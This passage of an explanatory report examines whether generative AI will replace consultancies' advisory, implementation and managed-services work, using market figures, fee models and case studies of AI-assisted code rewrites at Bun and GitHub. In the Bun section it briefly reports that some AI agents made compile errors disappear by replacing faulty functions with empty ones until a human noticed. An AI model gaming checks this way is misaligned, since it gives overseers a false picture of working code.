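# Consultancy firms and generative AI: whether clients still need human experts to adopt new technology

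## What consultancies sell and how they earn money

Organisations pay consultancies to advise them, to carry out projects for them, or both. Consultancies include strategy firms such as McKinsey, which advise boards; the advisory arms of the Big Four accountancy firms (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG); and IT services firms such as Accenture and Infosys, which build and run computer systems. Most charge, directly or indirectly, for their employees' time. Generative AI, software that produces text, code and images in response to instructions, can now do part of those employees' work. Clients also want help using AI, which consultancies sell. The technology could therefore shrink the industry or expand it, and the effect may well differ between parts of the industry.

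### Advice, implementation and managed services

Strategy advice helps a client's leaders make a decision. For example, a food manufacturer may want to know whether to start selling in a new country. A small team spends two or three months estimating demand, interviewing distributors and modelling costs, then presents a recommendation to the board. McKinsey, BCG and Bain are the best-known sellers of this work, and the Big Four compete with them through their own strategy arms. Van Beek, who entered consulting in 1983, writes in *A Hybrid Management Consulting Business Model* (2026) that these firms depend on relationships with chief executives that they have built over decades.

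Implementation means putting a technology into use by connecting it to data and systems, changing procedures, training staff and securing approval. Suppose the same manufacturer replaces its enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software that records its orders, stock and accounts. It buys the new software from a supplier such as SAP or Oracle and hires a systems integrator, a firm that installs software and connects it to a client's existing systems. The integrator transfers the old records, links the new system to the warehouse and the payroll, tests it and teaches people to use it. Accenture is the usual example of a dominant firm in this field. Its *Fact Sheet* gives revenue of $74.2 billion for the year to August 2026 and a staff of about 814,000. AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*, a summary of the firm's results, attributes more than 60 per cent of that revenue to work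 involving its ten largest technology partners.

Under a managed services contract, an outside firm runs a client's system or process for years. A manufacturer might have the firm's employees, often in India or another lower-cost country, check its invoices and arrange payment. ISG, a research firm that tracks outsourcing deals, lists Accenture, TCS, Infosys, Cognizant, Capgemini and IBM Consulting among the largest winners of such contracts over the past year in its *Global & Regional Service & Software Provider Standouts* (2026).

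One client often buys all of these in sequence. John-David Lovelock, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO Dive that technology chiefs use consulting when they rethink a strategy, then buy help with implementation and testing, and then managed services to run the result. Van Beek lists this as one of the trade's conflicts of interest, because a firm may recommend a digital overhaul and then sell the work of carrying it out.

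Consultancy contracts differ in how firmly they bind the client. According to Accenture's *2025 Irish Statutory Accounts*, its managed services contracts typically last several years, technology integration projects last six months to two years, and other consulting usually takes less than a year. Clients can end many of the consulting contracts with as little as 30 days' notice, while managed services contracts generally require longer notice and often carry a termination charge. At the end of August 2025, the work that clients could not cancel came to about $34 billion, roughly half a year's revenue. If clients decided that AI could replace what they buy, revenue from advice and short projects could fall within months, while revenue from managed services would probably take longer to fall.

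### How large the markets are

Analysts disagree on the size of each of these markets, and their totals for consulting as a whole differ more than threefold. Source Global Research's *Service line forecasts for 2026* (2026) puts global consulting at around $315 billion in 2026. The industry data publisher IBISWorld puts management consulting at $1.1 trillion in 2025. The trade site Consultancy.uk reported in *Global technology consulting market to surpass $400 billion in 2026* (2025) that technology consulting alone would pass $400 billion, more than Source Global Research's figure for all consulting.

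Most of the gap probably comes from analysts defining consulting differently, especially on whether it includes installing software. Some of it comes from guesswork about firms that publish nothing. The method can be rough, as with the British figure. Oxford Economics' *MCA Annual Industry Report 2026* (2026) takes the £10.9 billion that members of the Management Consultancies Association earned in 2025, assumes that members make up around half the industry, and doubles the number to get £21.8 billion.

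Good dollar figures for strategy advice are scarce, and the evidence supports an estimate little more precise than "tens of billions of dollars". Source Global Research publishes no figure on its open pages, but it expects strategy to be the third-largest service line in 2026. A third-ranked line cannot exceed a third of the total, so strategy comes to at most $105 billion on that firm's definitions. An undated industry guide, *Management Consulting*, gives just over $30 billion and is probably old. Technavio's *Strategy Consulting Market Size 2026-2030* (2026) gives $50.6 billion for large clients alone in 2024. There is reason to treat Technavio's numbers with caution, because it also expects the market to grow by 23.9 per cent a year, while Source Global Research forecasts 4 per cent for 2026.

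Implementation and managed services are far larger. In July, Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide spending on IT services of $1.57 trillion for 2026, up 5.3 per cent. Gartner's April forecast (2026) was $1.87 trillion, and nearly all of the difference is computing power rented over the internet, which the April total included and the July forecast lists separately at $287 billion. Neither forecast separates implementation from managed services. According to AlphaSense, Accenture earned $36.9 billion from consulting, which includes its technology projects, and $37.3 billion from managed services in fiscal 2026. If the whole market split the same way, each half would be worth roughly $800 billion, though one firm's revenue is weak evidence for a global estimate.

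A much smaller figure for managed services comes from BizTechReports' *Global Technology Demand Reaches Record High in Q4, Fueled by AI* (2026), which carries ISG's data. It reports 2,954 contracts awarded in 2025. The annual values it gives for IT outsourcing, engineering and back-office work add up to about $43 billion, or some $15 million a year per contract. ISG counts only commercial contracts worth at least $5 million a year, and the total covers only one year's awards, so it excludes earlier contracts that clients are still paying for.

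Although the figures are uncertain, strategy advice, which dominates the public image of consulting, clearly brings in only a small part of the money, at most about 7 per cent of what clients spend on IT services. An AI system that could only write excellent strategy papers would leave most of the industry's revenue unaffected. Much more of that revenue depends on whether AI can install and run systems.

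### The staffing pyramid

A traditional consultancy is structured like a pyramid. The partners at the top, who usually own the firm, win the work, keep the client's confidence and direct the project. Managers are below them, followed by a larger number of junior analysts and consultants. These junior staff work most of the hours, collecting data, building spreadsheets, and writing slides or code. Van Beek reports that clients complain of "bait and switch", meaning that senior people sell the project and junior people carry it out. The firm makes its profit from this division of labour.

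The firm bills a junior's time at a rate well above what the junior costs to employ, and it keeps the gap. Two ratios determine how much the gap is worth. Leverage is the number of junior staff per partner or senior on a consultancy's projects. Utilisation is the share of paid time that the firm bills to clients, so an analyst whom the firm pays for 40 hours and bills for 30 has a utilisation of 75 per cent. For one junior over a year:

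profit = (hourly billing rate × paid hours × utilisation) − cost of employing the junior

A partner's income is roughly this amount multiplied by leverage, plus whatever the partner's own hours bring in, minus shared costs such as offices and selling. High leverage turns a modest gap into a large income. Low utilisation quickly erases the gap, because the firm pays salaries whether or not it has work to bill. Accenture warns its shareholders that utilisation that is too high or too low can hurt the quality of work, drive people away and make projects harder to staff.

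Firms maintain the pyramid through a rule known as "up or out". They promote some juniors, encourage the others to leave, often for jobs in corporate strategy or private equity, and recruit new juniors. A firm that stopped recruiting would save money at first but run short of experienced managers some years later.

Most IT services firms are companies with outside shareholders rather than partnerships, but they also make money from the difference between what they charge for people and what those people cost. In fiscal 2025, for example, Accenture spent about 68 cents of each dollar of revenue on delivering services, 10 cents on sales and marketing, 6 cents on administration and 1 cent on restructuring, which left about 15 cents of operating profit.

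AI affects several parts of a consultancy's profit calculation at once. If software does an analyst's work, a partner needs fewer analysts, and the firm loses the margin it made on them unless it can maintain its price or find them other work. Accenture lists this among its risks, saying that automation will reduce demand for some services or the utilisation of its staff if new work does not replace the work lost.

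### Types of fee

With a time-based fee, the client pays for the hours or days that staff work. City AM's *AI is driving McKinsey's business model and talent overhaul* describes the traditional arrangement, in which the firm estimates the hours for a project and raises the fee if the work runs over. The client carries the risk of delay, and the consultancy has little financial reason to finish early.

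A fixed fee reverses this. The consultancy agrees a price with the client for a defined piece of work, then loses money if the job takes longer than planned and gains if it goes faster. A firm whose staff work twice as fast with AI therefore keeps the saving, at least until the client negotiates the next contract. Managed services suppliers often use a variant, charging per transaction, for instance per invoice.

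An outcome-based fee depends on a measured result for the client, such as costs saved. According to the Miami Herald, the consultancy usually still receives a fixed minimum, and the rest depends on whether the client reaches the agreed target. A McKinsey partner told reporters in November 2025 that about a quarter of the firm's global fees depended on outcomes, while an unnamed source cited by City AM put performance-based pay at roughly a third. Both figures come from people close to the firm, and McKinsey may not be typical.

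The label also covers very different arrangements. Accenture reports that many of its contracts include incentives or penalties tied to costs, benefits or deadlines, some of them at the client's discretion. A bonus for finishing on schedule ties the fee to results much less closely than a share of the client's savings does. Van Beek points out that clients often struggle to measure what advice did for them, especially when the effects take years to appear. This limits the use of such fees, because both sides must be able to measure the result a fee depends on.

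### What AI can do in this work

By late 2026 generative AI can produce much of what a junior consultant hands to a manager. It can summarise hundreds of documents, draft an interview guide or a market study, build a spreadsheet model, lay out slides, and write and test code. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, can take on longer assignments, such as gathering data, analysing it and writing up the findings, or converting an old program into a newer programming language. In software they often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes that people have to catch, and they need access to the client's data and systems, which may take weeks to arrange in a large organisation. Accenture told shareholders in its 2025 accounts that automation, including AI, had already replaced some of its people's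 tasks and would replace more.

### Three questions that people often confuse

Arguments about whether AI will put consultants out of business tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

- **Do clients need help?** This depends on the clients: whether a bank or a hospital has the knowledge and the spare staff to put a new technology into use by itself.
- **Do they need it from consultancies?** A client could instead hire a permanent team, or turn to the company that developed the AI. Accenture already counts in-house IT departments among its competitors, and it warns that clients and technology partners may develop AI skills of their own.
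- **Does the help take many people?** This depends on how much of the work still requires human labour, whoever employs the humans.

A hospital that cannot install an AI system on its own might hire its usual consultancy and find that the job takes eight people, where a similar one used to take forty. The hospital would still need consultants, but most of the consulting jobs on that project would be gone. Alternatively, the job might still take forty people, all employed by an AI developer. For a consultancy that relies on leverage and time-based fees, the first case could hurt almost as much as the second, because the firm would keep the client but bill only a fifth of the hours.

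## The case that clients will still need consultants

People who expect consultancies to survive AI usually concede that software can do much of a junior consultant's work. But an organisation has to change how it works before a new technology is of much use to it, and they think this change will stay slow and still require people. They also expect clients to keep hiring outsiders who have made the same changes elsewhere.

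### Co-invention

The economics behind this argument predates generative AI. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein studied why large companies were slow to replace mainframes, which were big central computers, with networks of smaller machines. They attributed much of the delay to co-invention, the changes to procedures, skills and software that users must devise before a general technology is useful to them. A manufacturer can sell the same computer to a bank and an airline, but the bank has to work out how its own loan officers will use it. Companies with elaborate mainframe systems tended to move late because they had the most to reinvent.

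Suppose a company buys a generative AI model that can read any invoice. The company still has to decide which invoices a person should check, who is responsible for a wrong payment, how the model gets access to the accounts and what the clerks will do instead. The AI developer cannot make these decisions in advance, because the answers differ from one company to the next.

But companies have some problems in common, and consultants can apply what they learn from one client to the next. A consultancy that has automated invoices for six companies knows which exceptions turn up and which approvals take longest, so the seventh doesn't have to pay for the same mistakes. In 1992, the sociologist Paul Attewell made a similar point about early business computing. Tracelight's *Why Consulting is Eating the World*, a software vendor's blog post, states the sales pitch: when the rules change, the fastest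 way to respond is to hire someone who has already seen the change elsewhere. IBM, which sells consulting, reports $4.5 billion in productivity gains from using AI in its own operations and says it now brings the methods it tested there to clients.

This advantage depends on someone having already solved the problem. With a new technology, there may be no such person, or that person may work for the client. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report, quotes Oliver Dörler, head of AI at Commerzbank, Germany's second-largest lender, as saying the bank often found that consultants "learn more from us than we learn from them". Commerzbank is not a typical client, since it plans to invest €600 million in AI by 2030, and a regional hospital would probably have more to learn from an outsider. But the example suggests that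 the largest clients, which can afford their own AI teams, may benefit least from consultants' experience.

Tracelight also claims that management consulting has grown faster than GDP in every decade since the 1920s, through the arrival of personal computers, the internet and offshoring. Even if that is right, it is only limited evidence that clients will still need consultants, because those technologies gave consultants new things to install and, apart from spreadsheets, did little of their analysis for them.

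### Five things clients pay for

In November 2026 Rod Moshtagi and Sayash Kapoor published an essay that divides the value of consulting into analysis, judgment, coordination, credibility and accountability. According to the summary in *Consulting firms were never really selling slides* (Neely, 2026), they argue that AI mainly replaces analysis.

- Analysis is estimating how much the merger would save.
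- Judgment is deciding whether to trust the estimate, and whether merging the teams is the right thing to be considering at all.
- Coordination is getting both sales directors, the IT department and the personnel department to act in the right order.
- Credibility is the board's willingness to believe the figure, which may be low if it comes from the director who would run the merged team.
- Accountability is having someone who must answer for the plan if it fails.

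An AI system can produce an estimate in minutes, but that gives a sales director who stands to lose a budget no more reason to accept it. Neely, who sells advice to companies, thinks much of a consultant's fee has always paid for work other than the estimate.

The figures Moshtagi and Kapoor cite are weaker than their reasoning. They note that spending on strategy consulting grew by 2.3 per cent in 2025, with a forecast of 4 per cent for 2026. The 2025 growth was close to inflation, so clients bought little more than before. They also cite Accenture's $2.7 billion of revenue from advanced AI in fiscal 2025, which was triple the year before but only about 4 per cent of the firm's total. These figures show that AI had not yet caused a collapse, but not which of the five things clients were paying for. They would also look much the same if clients were merely slow to cancel.

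Accountability is probably the weakest item on the list. A consultancy that charges by the day keeps its fee when a recommendation fails, while the executives who approved it take most of the blame. The consultancy risks its reputation and perhaps its next contract. It has more at stake under an outcome-based fee, but even McKinsey earns most of its fees in other ways.

Armstrong (2026), in *Who needs consultants in the age of AI?*, a Financial Times column from August, similarly separated analysis from the rest of consultants' work. *Consultant heal thyself*, a reply by a group of consultants, sets out his reasoning. Armstrong suggests that anything that can go into a slide deck is becoming a commodity, and that deciding what an organisation should do is easier than getting it to act. Its executives have different incentives and beliefs, and much of what they know is unwritten or politically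 awkward. A consultant has to win their trust, find out what is happening and build enough agreement to proceed, which one of Armstrong's interviewees calls a "contact sport". Armstrong writes that analysis used to be the meal and this human work the special sauce, but that AI is taking over the analysis and leaving consultants to sell "just sauce".

The consultants who replied accept most of this but object that Armstrong has mistaken the amount of work for its value. They argue that analysis took up most of a team's hours, but the valuable part was judging whether the client had asked the right question, which of two contradictory findings to believe, and when the evidence was strong enough to act on. They worry less about AI inventing facts than about it giving sensible but slightly wrong answers, such as a plan that would suit most companies but not the client. If they are right, a client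 cannot simply take over the analysis and hire consultants for the persuasion, because someone experienced has to check the analysis as it develops.

The same consultants raise a problem with that version of the case. Juniors acquired judgement by doing the laborious work of collecting evidence, which AI now does, and by having senior colleagues criticise their conclusions. A consultancy that automates this work may in ten years have too few people with the judgement it sells.

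Judgement may also be less safe from AI than coordination or credibility. Kapoor and the other co-founders of STABL, a non-profit research organisation, argue that AI does far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. As evidence, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had produced. They expect the models to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test, so this support for the case could disappear, whereas a sales director's unwillingness to give up a budget does not depend on how good the model is.

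### When every competitor can buy the same analysis

Moshtagi and Kapoor also argue that competition should move spending from analysis to implementation. If two rival food companies can ask the same model whether to enter the Polish market, and both get a good answer for a few dollars, the answer gives neither an advantage. The company that acts on it faster or better will gain.

There is decent evidence that analysis is becoming cheap. An industry insider writing for IT-Online says clients can now use AI to compare themselves with industry standards and draft a credible plan before their first call with a consultant. Some also use it to check consultants' claims during meetings. Shar (2026), in *AI is a positive for consulting*, complains that West Monroe, a top-50 American consultancy, has begun giving away strategy documents written by AI. Sam Shar runs a competing consultancy and has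 a reason to object, but West Monroe would be unlikely to give away documents it could still sell at a good price. AI may also give different clients similar advice. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports researchers' warnings that AI responds to workplace problems with "trendslop", poor advice that follows management fashion.

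But the same reasoning applies to consultants. Their main selling point is that they have done the job for other companies, often the client's competitors. If a method gives no advantage once everyone can buy it, buying it from a consultancy gives none either. Dörler draws this conclusion for Commerzbank, which believes it keeps a competitive edge by doing more of the work itself.

The two arguments are compatible if clients hire consultants mainly to keep up with their rivals. A company that installs a new payroll system wants it to work, and is happy to buy a method that fifty other companies have used, because it does not expect to beat its rivals at payroll. For work that sets a company apart, such as pricing risk at an insurer, the competition argument is a reason to keep the project in-house.

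### A hundred-day project

How much AI can shorten a project depends on how much of the project it speeds up. Suppose analysis and coding take 30 days of a 100-day project, and interviews, negotiations, approvals, training and trials with users take the other 70. If AI makes the analysis and coding ten times faster, they take 3 days and the whole project still takes 73. Doing them instantly would save only 3 more days.

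Computer scientists know this relationship as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it to the design of computers. If *p* is the share of the project that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, then:

days remaining = 100 × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

The example makes AI look weak because it assumes that *p* is 0.3 and that AI does nothing for the other 70 days. Either assumption could be wrong, so the table changes both and keeps the tenfold speed-up.

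| Days of analysis and coding, out of 100 | Days remaining if other work is unchanged | If AI cuts other work by a fifth | If AI cuts other work by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73 | 59 | 38 |
| 50 | 55 | 45 | 30 |
| 70 | 37 | 31 | 22 |

The share varies between projects. Before Commerzbank could update an old IT system, outside suppliers sometimes spent months reading its code to find out which other systems depended on it. Dörler says AI can now prepare that analysis within days. A project like that belongs near the bottom of the table, while a merger of two sales teams probably belongs near the top.

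AI agents can also shorten some of the other work. They can write training material, run tests, prepare approval documents and chase departments for replies. Bayer, the German drugmaker, has 30 agents supporting coding and testing in a six-year overhaul of its SAP-based system, and the manager in charge told the Financial Times that he wants significantly fewer consultants on each deployment. SAP claims that changes to its software will cut the cost of external consultants by up to 50 per cent. If cost is proportional to days, then to save 50 per cent, analysis and coding would have to take up about 56 of the 100 days, or AI would have to cut the other 70 days by a third. Aiman Ezzat, chief executive of the consultancy Capgemini, laughed at SAP's figure and said his firm does not see 50 per cent, though he agreed that implementation has become cheaper and faster. Both companies have a commercial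 interest in the figure, and the true saving may well be less than 50 per cent.

Kapoor and colleagues believe that organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects, but they do not treat such limits as permanent. They describe finding a bottleneck as the start of analysis. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they say the next step is to ask whether the trials could be faster. Companies can ask the same about their approvals. If analysis takes three days and approval takes forty, executives have a much stronger reason to simplify approval than they did when analysis took thirty days.

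Even where the 30/70 split holds, a consultancy's billable work falls by more than the project's length, because consultancies bill for people, and analysis and coding use the most juniors. If ten people work on the 30 days of analysis and coding and four work on the other 70 days, the consultancy bills 300 + 280 = 580 person-days. After the tenfold speed-up, it bills 30 + 280 = 310. The project takes 27 per cent less time, but the consultancy loses 47 per cent of its billable work.

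### *The Deployment Wall*

In *The Deployment Wall*, Fabricio Costa (2026) of HCLTech, an IT services firm, describes where AI projects slow down. Costa writes that models are now good enough and similar enough that the choice of model seldom decides whether a project succeeds. A company has to get through six stages: selecting a model, connecting it to the company's data and systems, setting up monitoring and accountability, redesigning work around it, persuading staff to use it, and obtaining a measurable financial result. A project that fails at any stage produces no financial return.

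The pass rates multiply across the stages, so if 60 per cent of projects pass each one, about 5 per cent (0.6⁶) pass all six. This is close to a 2025 finding by Project NANDA at MIT, which Costa cites, that about 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. But Costa says the rates are illustrative, and he chose them to be consistent with findings like this one, so the match is not evidence for the model. If 80 per cent of projects passed each stage, 26 per cent would succeed. The pilots also used models from 2025 or earlier, which were much weaker than current ones. Some failures that look organisational may have happened because staff gave up on a tool that made too many mistakes.

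Costa's best example is a global bank that built an impressive regulatory compliance assistant over a weekend. The bank then spent nine months and roughly $2 million trying to fit it to old, scattered data and to the rules on which employees may see what, before abandoning the project. A better model could have shortened only the weekend's work. This is a single anonymous case, and Costa describes his observations as a non-random selection from his own work, but it shows that building an assistant can be easier than fitting it to a company's data and access rules.

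He also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are forming alliances with consultancies and building deployment teams. If better models were enough, the companies could just sell access. This is better evidence than the survival rates, because the developers are spending their own money. It shows that clients currently need skilled people to install AI, though those people may end up working for the developers.

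Costa's advice to clients favours consultancies less than one might expect from someone at an IT services firm. He tells buyers to treat a heavy need for consultants as a warning that the product is hard to install. He recommends a small permanent in-house team of data engineers, security specialists, someone responsible for governance and people who can lead changes in working practices. He also expects adoption to become easier as suppliers build more of the necessary connections and controls into their products.

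### Why hire an outsider?

A company that needs to change its procedures may not need a consultancy to do it. Co-invention requires somebody to redesign the work, but the 70 slow days in the example would be just as slow whether the company's own staff or consultants did the work. The case for consultancies therefore depends on a separate reason for clients to use outsiders.

Most of the people who argue that clients will still need consultants earn their living from consulting. Rob Hornby and David Garfield, who jointly run the consultancy AlixPartners, argue in *AI threatens consultants but they won’t go the way of Blockbuster* that trust will determine the industry's future. Ted Levine, a senior executive at Capgemini, stresses trust and industry expertise in an interview with Lorica (2026), *Why One Consulting Giant Increased Graduate Hiring Tenfold*. Armstrong is a journalist and Kapoor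 a researcher, so they have less to gain, although Kapoor's organisation was founded on the belief that organisations change slowly. Clients' behaviour is more informative than any of these people's arguments.

A client may need many specialists for a short time, which is one reason to hire consultants. A company that replaces its ERP system every fifteen years would be foolish to employ forty experts permanently. This reasoning is sound for large, rare projects but less convincing for AI, because new models arrive every few months and a company may have to keep revising its procedures, which would give a permanent team enough to do.

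Consultants can also be useful when a company's own managers have too much at stake. The Irish Times reports that Volkswagen consulted McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group while deciding whether to stop production at four German plants and shed as many as 100,000 jobs. British American Tobacco called consultants "more important" during its three-year drive to save money with AI, which started with cutting 5,500 jobs and moving 3,500 more to outside firms. Any manager at either company who recommended such cuts would be suspected of protecting a department. These examples fit Moshtagi and Kapoor's account of credibility, though a sceptic would say the boards hired consultants to justify decisions they had already made.

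On ordinary projects, the client may have the advantage over the consultant. Much of the knowledge Armstrong describes is unwritten, and the client's managers already have it. SharkNinja, an American appliance maker, needed outside help but not a consultancy when it used Palantir's technology to analyse its promotions in an eight-week project. Its chief executive, Mark Barrocas, said that pairing technology suppliers with the heads of his departments worked much better than hiring a consultant who "doesn't necessarily know the business".

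Clients' experience of consultancies is mixed too. In a survey by Source Global Research, only one in three clients said that an IT transformation overseen by outside advisers had been wholly successful. Some 55 per cent expected to use the Big Four more over the next year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that consultants are obsolete, but that share had fallen steeply from 80 per cent a year earlier. The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in their book *The Big Con* that consultants' guidance is dubious at best and can make organisations work worse.

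It is also unclear how long clients will need this help. In *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)* (2026), Neely discusses engineers whom technology suppliers send to work inside client organisations. He argues that AI has to be fitted to each client's processes, data and exceptions, and that this takes skilled people on site. But he acknowledges that the need may be temporary if those people solve the common problems and suppliers then build the solutions into standard products.

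Jacob Thaysen, a former management consultant who now runs the gene-sequencing company Illumina, told the Financial Times that AI lets his company "take a stab" at more projects before it calls in the big implementers. He thinks the future of consultancy lies more in advising leaders. That would preserve the work where judgement and credibility give consultants the most protection, but it would leave them relying on the much smaller market for strategy advice.

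## The case that AI replaces what clients used to buy

The idea that consultancies will lose their work to something cheaper predates generative AI. Christensen, Wang and van Bever argued in *Consulting on the Cusp of Disruption* (2013) that the forces that had upended steelmaking and publishing were starting to reach consulting. In Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption, a cheap and at first inferior product wins the least demanding customers, improves, and eventually takes most of the market.

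### A prediction from 2013

Strategy firms sell research, analysis and judgement as one package at one price. Christensen and his co-authors argued that opacity and agility had protected this arrangement, but that both protections were wearing away. Opacity meant that clients could not easily tell how good the advice was, so they relied on the firm's reputation and on its consultants' education and manner, according to Coatings World's *Business Corner*, a trade magazine column about their article. Agility meant that a consultancy could move into a new field quickly because it had no heavy assets, such as steel mills, to write off.

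Christensen and colleagues expected clients to start buying the parts of the package separately. StrategyU, a website about consulting, lists the expected rivals as specialist providers, freelance platforms such as Eden McCallum and Business Talent Group, and data tools that would do junior consultants' analysis. Christensen and colleagues saw an early sign of this in McKinsey Solutions, a line of products that did not depend on sending a team to the client, and interpreted it as McKinsey's hedge against disruption. *Disrupting the Disruptors* recounts that experienced consultants scoffed at the prediction, arguing that clients would always have new problems.

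For a long time the consultants were right. In *The Management Consulting Business*, McGrath (2019) found the market leaders still thriving six years later, some with double-digit growth. Her $250 billion valuation of strategy consulting must include much more than strategy, but the industry was clearly growing.

The collapse of consulting predicted in 2013 has not happened thirteen years later, which is a good reason to be wary of the same prediction about AI. But the substitutes available in 2013 were weaker. A freelance consultant still charges by the day, and a data tool still needs an analyst to run it. An AI model can do much of the analyst's work for a few dollars. Clients can also use it to get a second opinion on a consultancy's slides, which makes the advice less opaque.

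The argument now goes further than it did in the 2013 article. The current claim is that clients can get routine advice directly from AI, that AI also shortens implementation, and that clients need less expertise to adopt a technology they can instruct in ordinary language. If all of this is true, many clients will have little left to hire a consultancy for.

### Advice that clients get for themselves

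KPMG's global head of consulting told CNBC in November 2026 that nobody pays for some advice anymore. This admission deserves some weight because it comes from a seller of advice, but KPMG also sells AI deployment and gains if clients come to see older services as outdated.

Some buyers agree. In *The Irish Times*, several executives claim that ChatGPT or Claude can produce, in a fraction of the time, a market research report almost as good as one from McKinsey or Boston Consulting Group. Companies have already handled market research and other smaller jobs without outside advisers, and their success has encouraged them to try more. Fraser adds in *AI and Consulting* that many executives were disappointed by earlier change projects. They used to have no alternative to hiring consultants again, but now they are told that AI can do the tedious analysis for almost nothing.

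This part of the argument is probably correct for work such as market summaries and comparisons with competitors. But "almost as good" is the executives' impression, and they may judge the AI reports too generously because they are pleased to have saved a large fee. A client also learns less from comparing two reports than from seeing which one led to the better decision, and that can take years. Even if AI reports are just as good, strategy advice is a small part of clients' spending.

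### Bun: 535,000 lines in 11 days

Much more spending is at stake in implementation. Source Global Research estimates that clients will spend $420 billion on technology consultants in 2026, including $236 billion on implementation. The total evidently uses a wider definition than the firm's $315 billion estimate for all consulting. Dominik Asam, SAP's finance chief, predicts that AI will "massively displace" parts of consulting. SAP would benefit, since its software becomes easier to sell when it costs less to install.

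The most detailed evidence that AI can do this kind of work comes from two companies that rewrote large programs in a different programming language in 2026. Programmers used to consider such rewrites a terrible idea. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a project planned for nine months could take more than two years, because colleagues kept adding features to the old version, which the new one then had to match.

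Bun is a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to manage memory themselves. Small mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, catches many of those mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating Bun's 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

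Sumner did it in 11 days in May with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He first discussed the work with Claude for about three hours, which produced a written guide to translating Zig into Rust, and then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. When he started on the rest, the agents soon began undoing one another's work, so he changed their instructions and divided them among four separate copies of the code. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others checked its code for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them.

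The first complete translation had about 16,000 errors that stopped it from compiling (turning into a program the computer can run), and some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The agents then ran Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, and kept fixing failures until every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

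The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, which The Pragmatic Engineer compares to a year's base salary for one software engineer at a mid-tier American company. By that measure, three engineers would have cost roughly $495,000, so the AI cost a third of the payroll it replaced. The engineering time fell from three years to less than two weeks, so a consultancy charging by the hour for the job would have lost almost all of its billable hours.

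The 11 days do not include everything needed to release the new version. In late July, Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that there was still no release and that the $165,000 did not seem to cover the computers that ran the tests. Piirainen, a disillusioned user, listed a series of missed release dates in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Bun's release notes (2026) are dated 20 August, 98 days after Sumner merged the new code. Other work must have caused part of that delay, since the release also added many features and fixed more than 2,900 issues. Anthropic had been using the Rust version inside its own coding tool since June, apparently without trouble. Sumner knows of 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. Even counting the whole period until August, the project took less than four months.

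### GitHub: 800,000 lines in three and a half months

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding assistant. Stephen Toub, a senior Microsoft engineer, led the work and described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust.

Toub's team at GitHub was more cautious than Bun, replacing one component at a time while customers kept using the product. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that this took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub issued 135 releases during the work. Toub estimated that the rewrite took around $120,000 of AI and roughly three weeks of his own time, and thought that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

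GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) considers that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. The three weeks do not include their time. Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines, so GitHub relied heavily on automated tests.

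### How far the rewrites apply to ordinary clients

Microsoft once advertised a job with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines within months. Bun's translation was completed at a faster rate than Microsoft's target. Van Deursen's warning still seems reasonable for the organisations he had in mind, such as banks and government departments with old systems that worry their boards.

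AI is unusually well suited to rewriting existing software. Engineer's Codex explains that the old program serves as the specification, so an agent can check whether the new one does the same thing. Building a new system is harder because people have to decide what it should do, and they often change their minds when they see it. Agents can also miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. The Pragmatic Engineer thinks other companies could repeat Bun's success if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code, a very thorough set of tests and the money for AI. A regional insurer with a claims system from the 1990s may have the money but not the engineer or the tests.

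Most of a systems integrator's work also differs from a rewrite. When a manufacturer replaces its ERP system, it usually wants some of its procedures to change, and its clerks have to learn the new ones. Bun's users were supposed to notice as little as possible. The rewrites provide strong evidence that AI can cut the labour of coding and testing by far more than the tenfold speed-up assumed in the hundred-day example, but little evidence about the rest of the work in that example.

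Neither project took work away from a consultancy. Sumner says that without AI he would have kept fixing bugs one at a time, and GitHub says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before. AI will do some work that no one would have paid people to do. Both companies also had a commercial reason to publicise their success, since Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, and GitHub sells Copilot.

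Capgemini's Aiman Ezzat argues that the industry has absorbed large labour savings before. He estimates that his firm would need three or four times as many people if it still worked as it did 20 years ago. But that gain came over two decades, while Bun's came within a fortnight.

### Instructions in ordinary language

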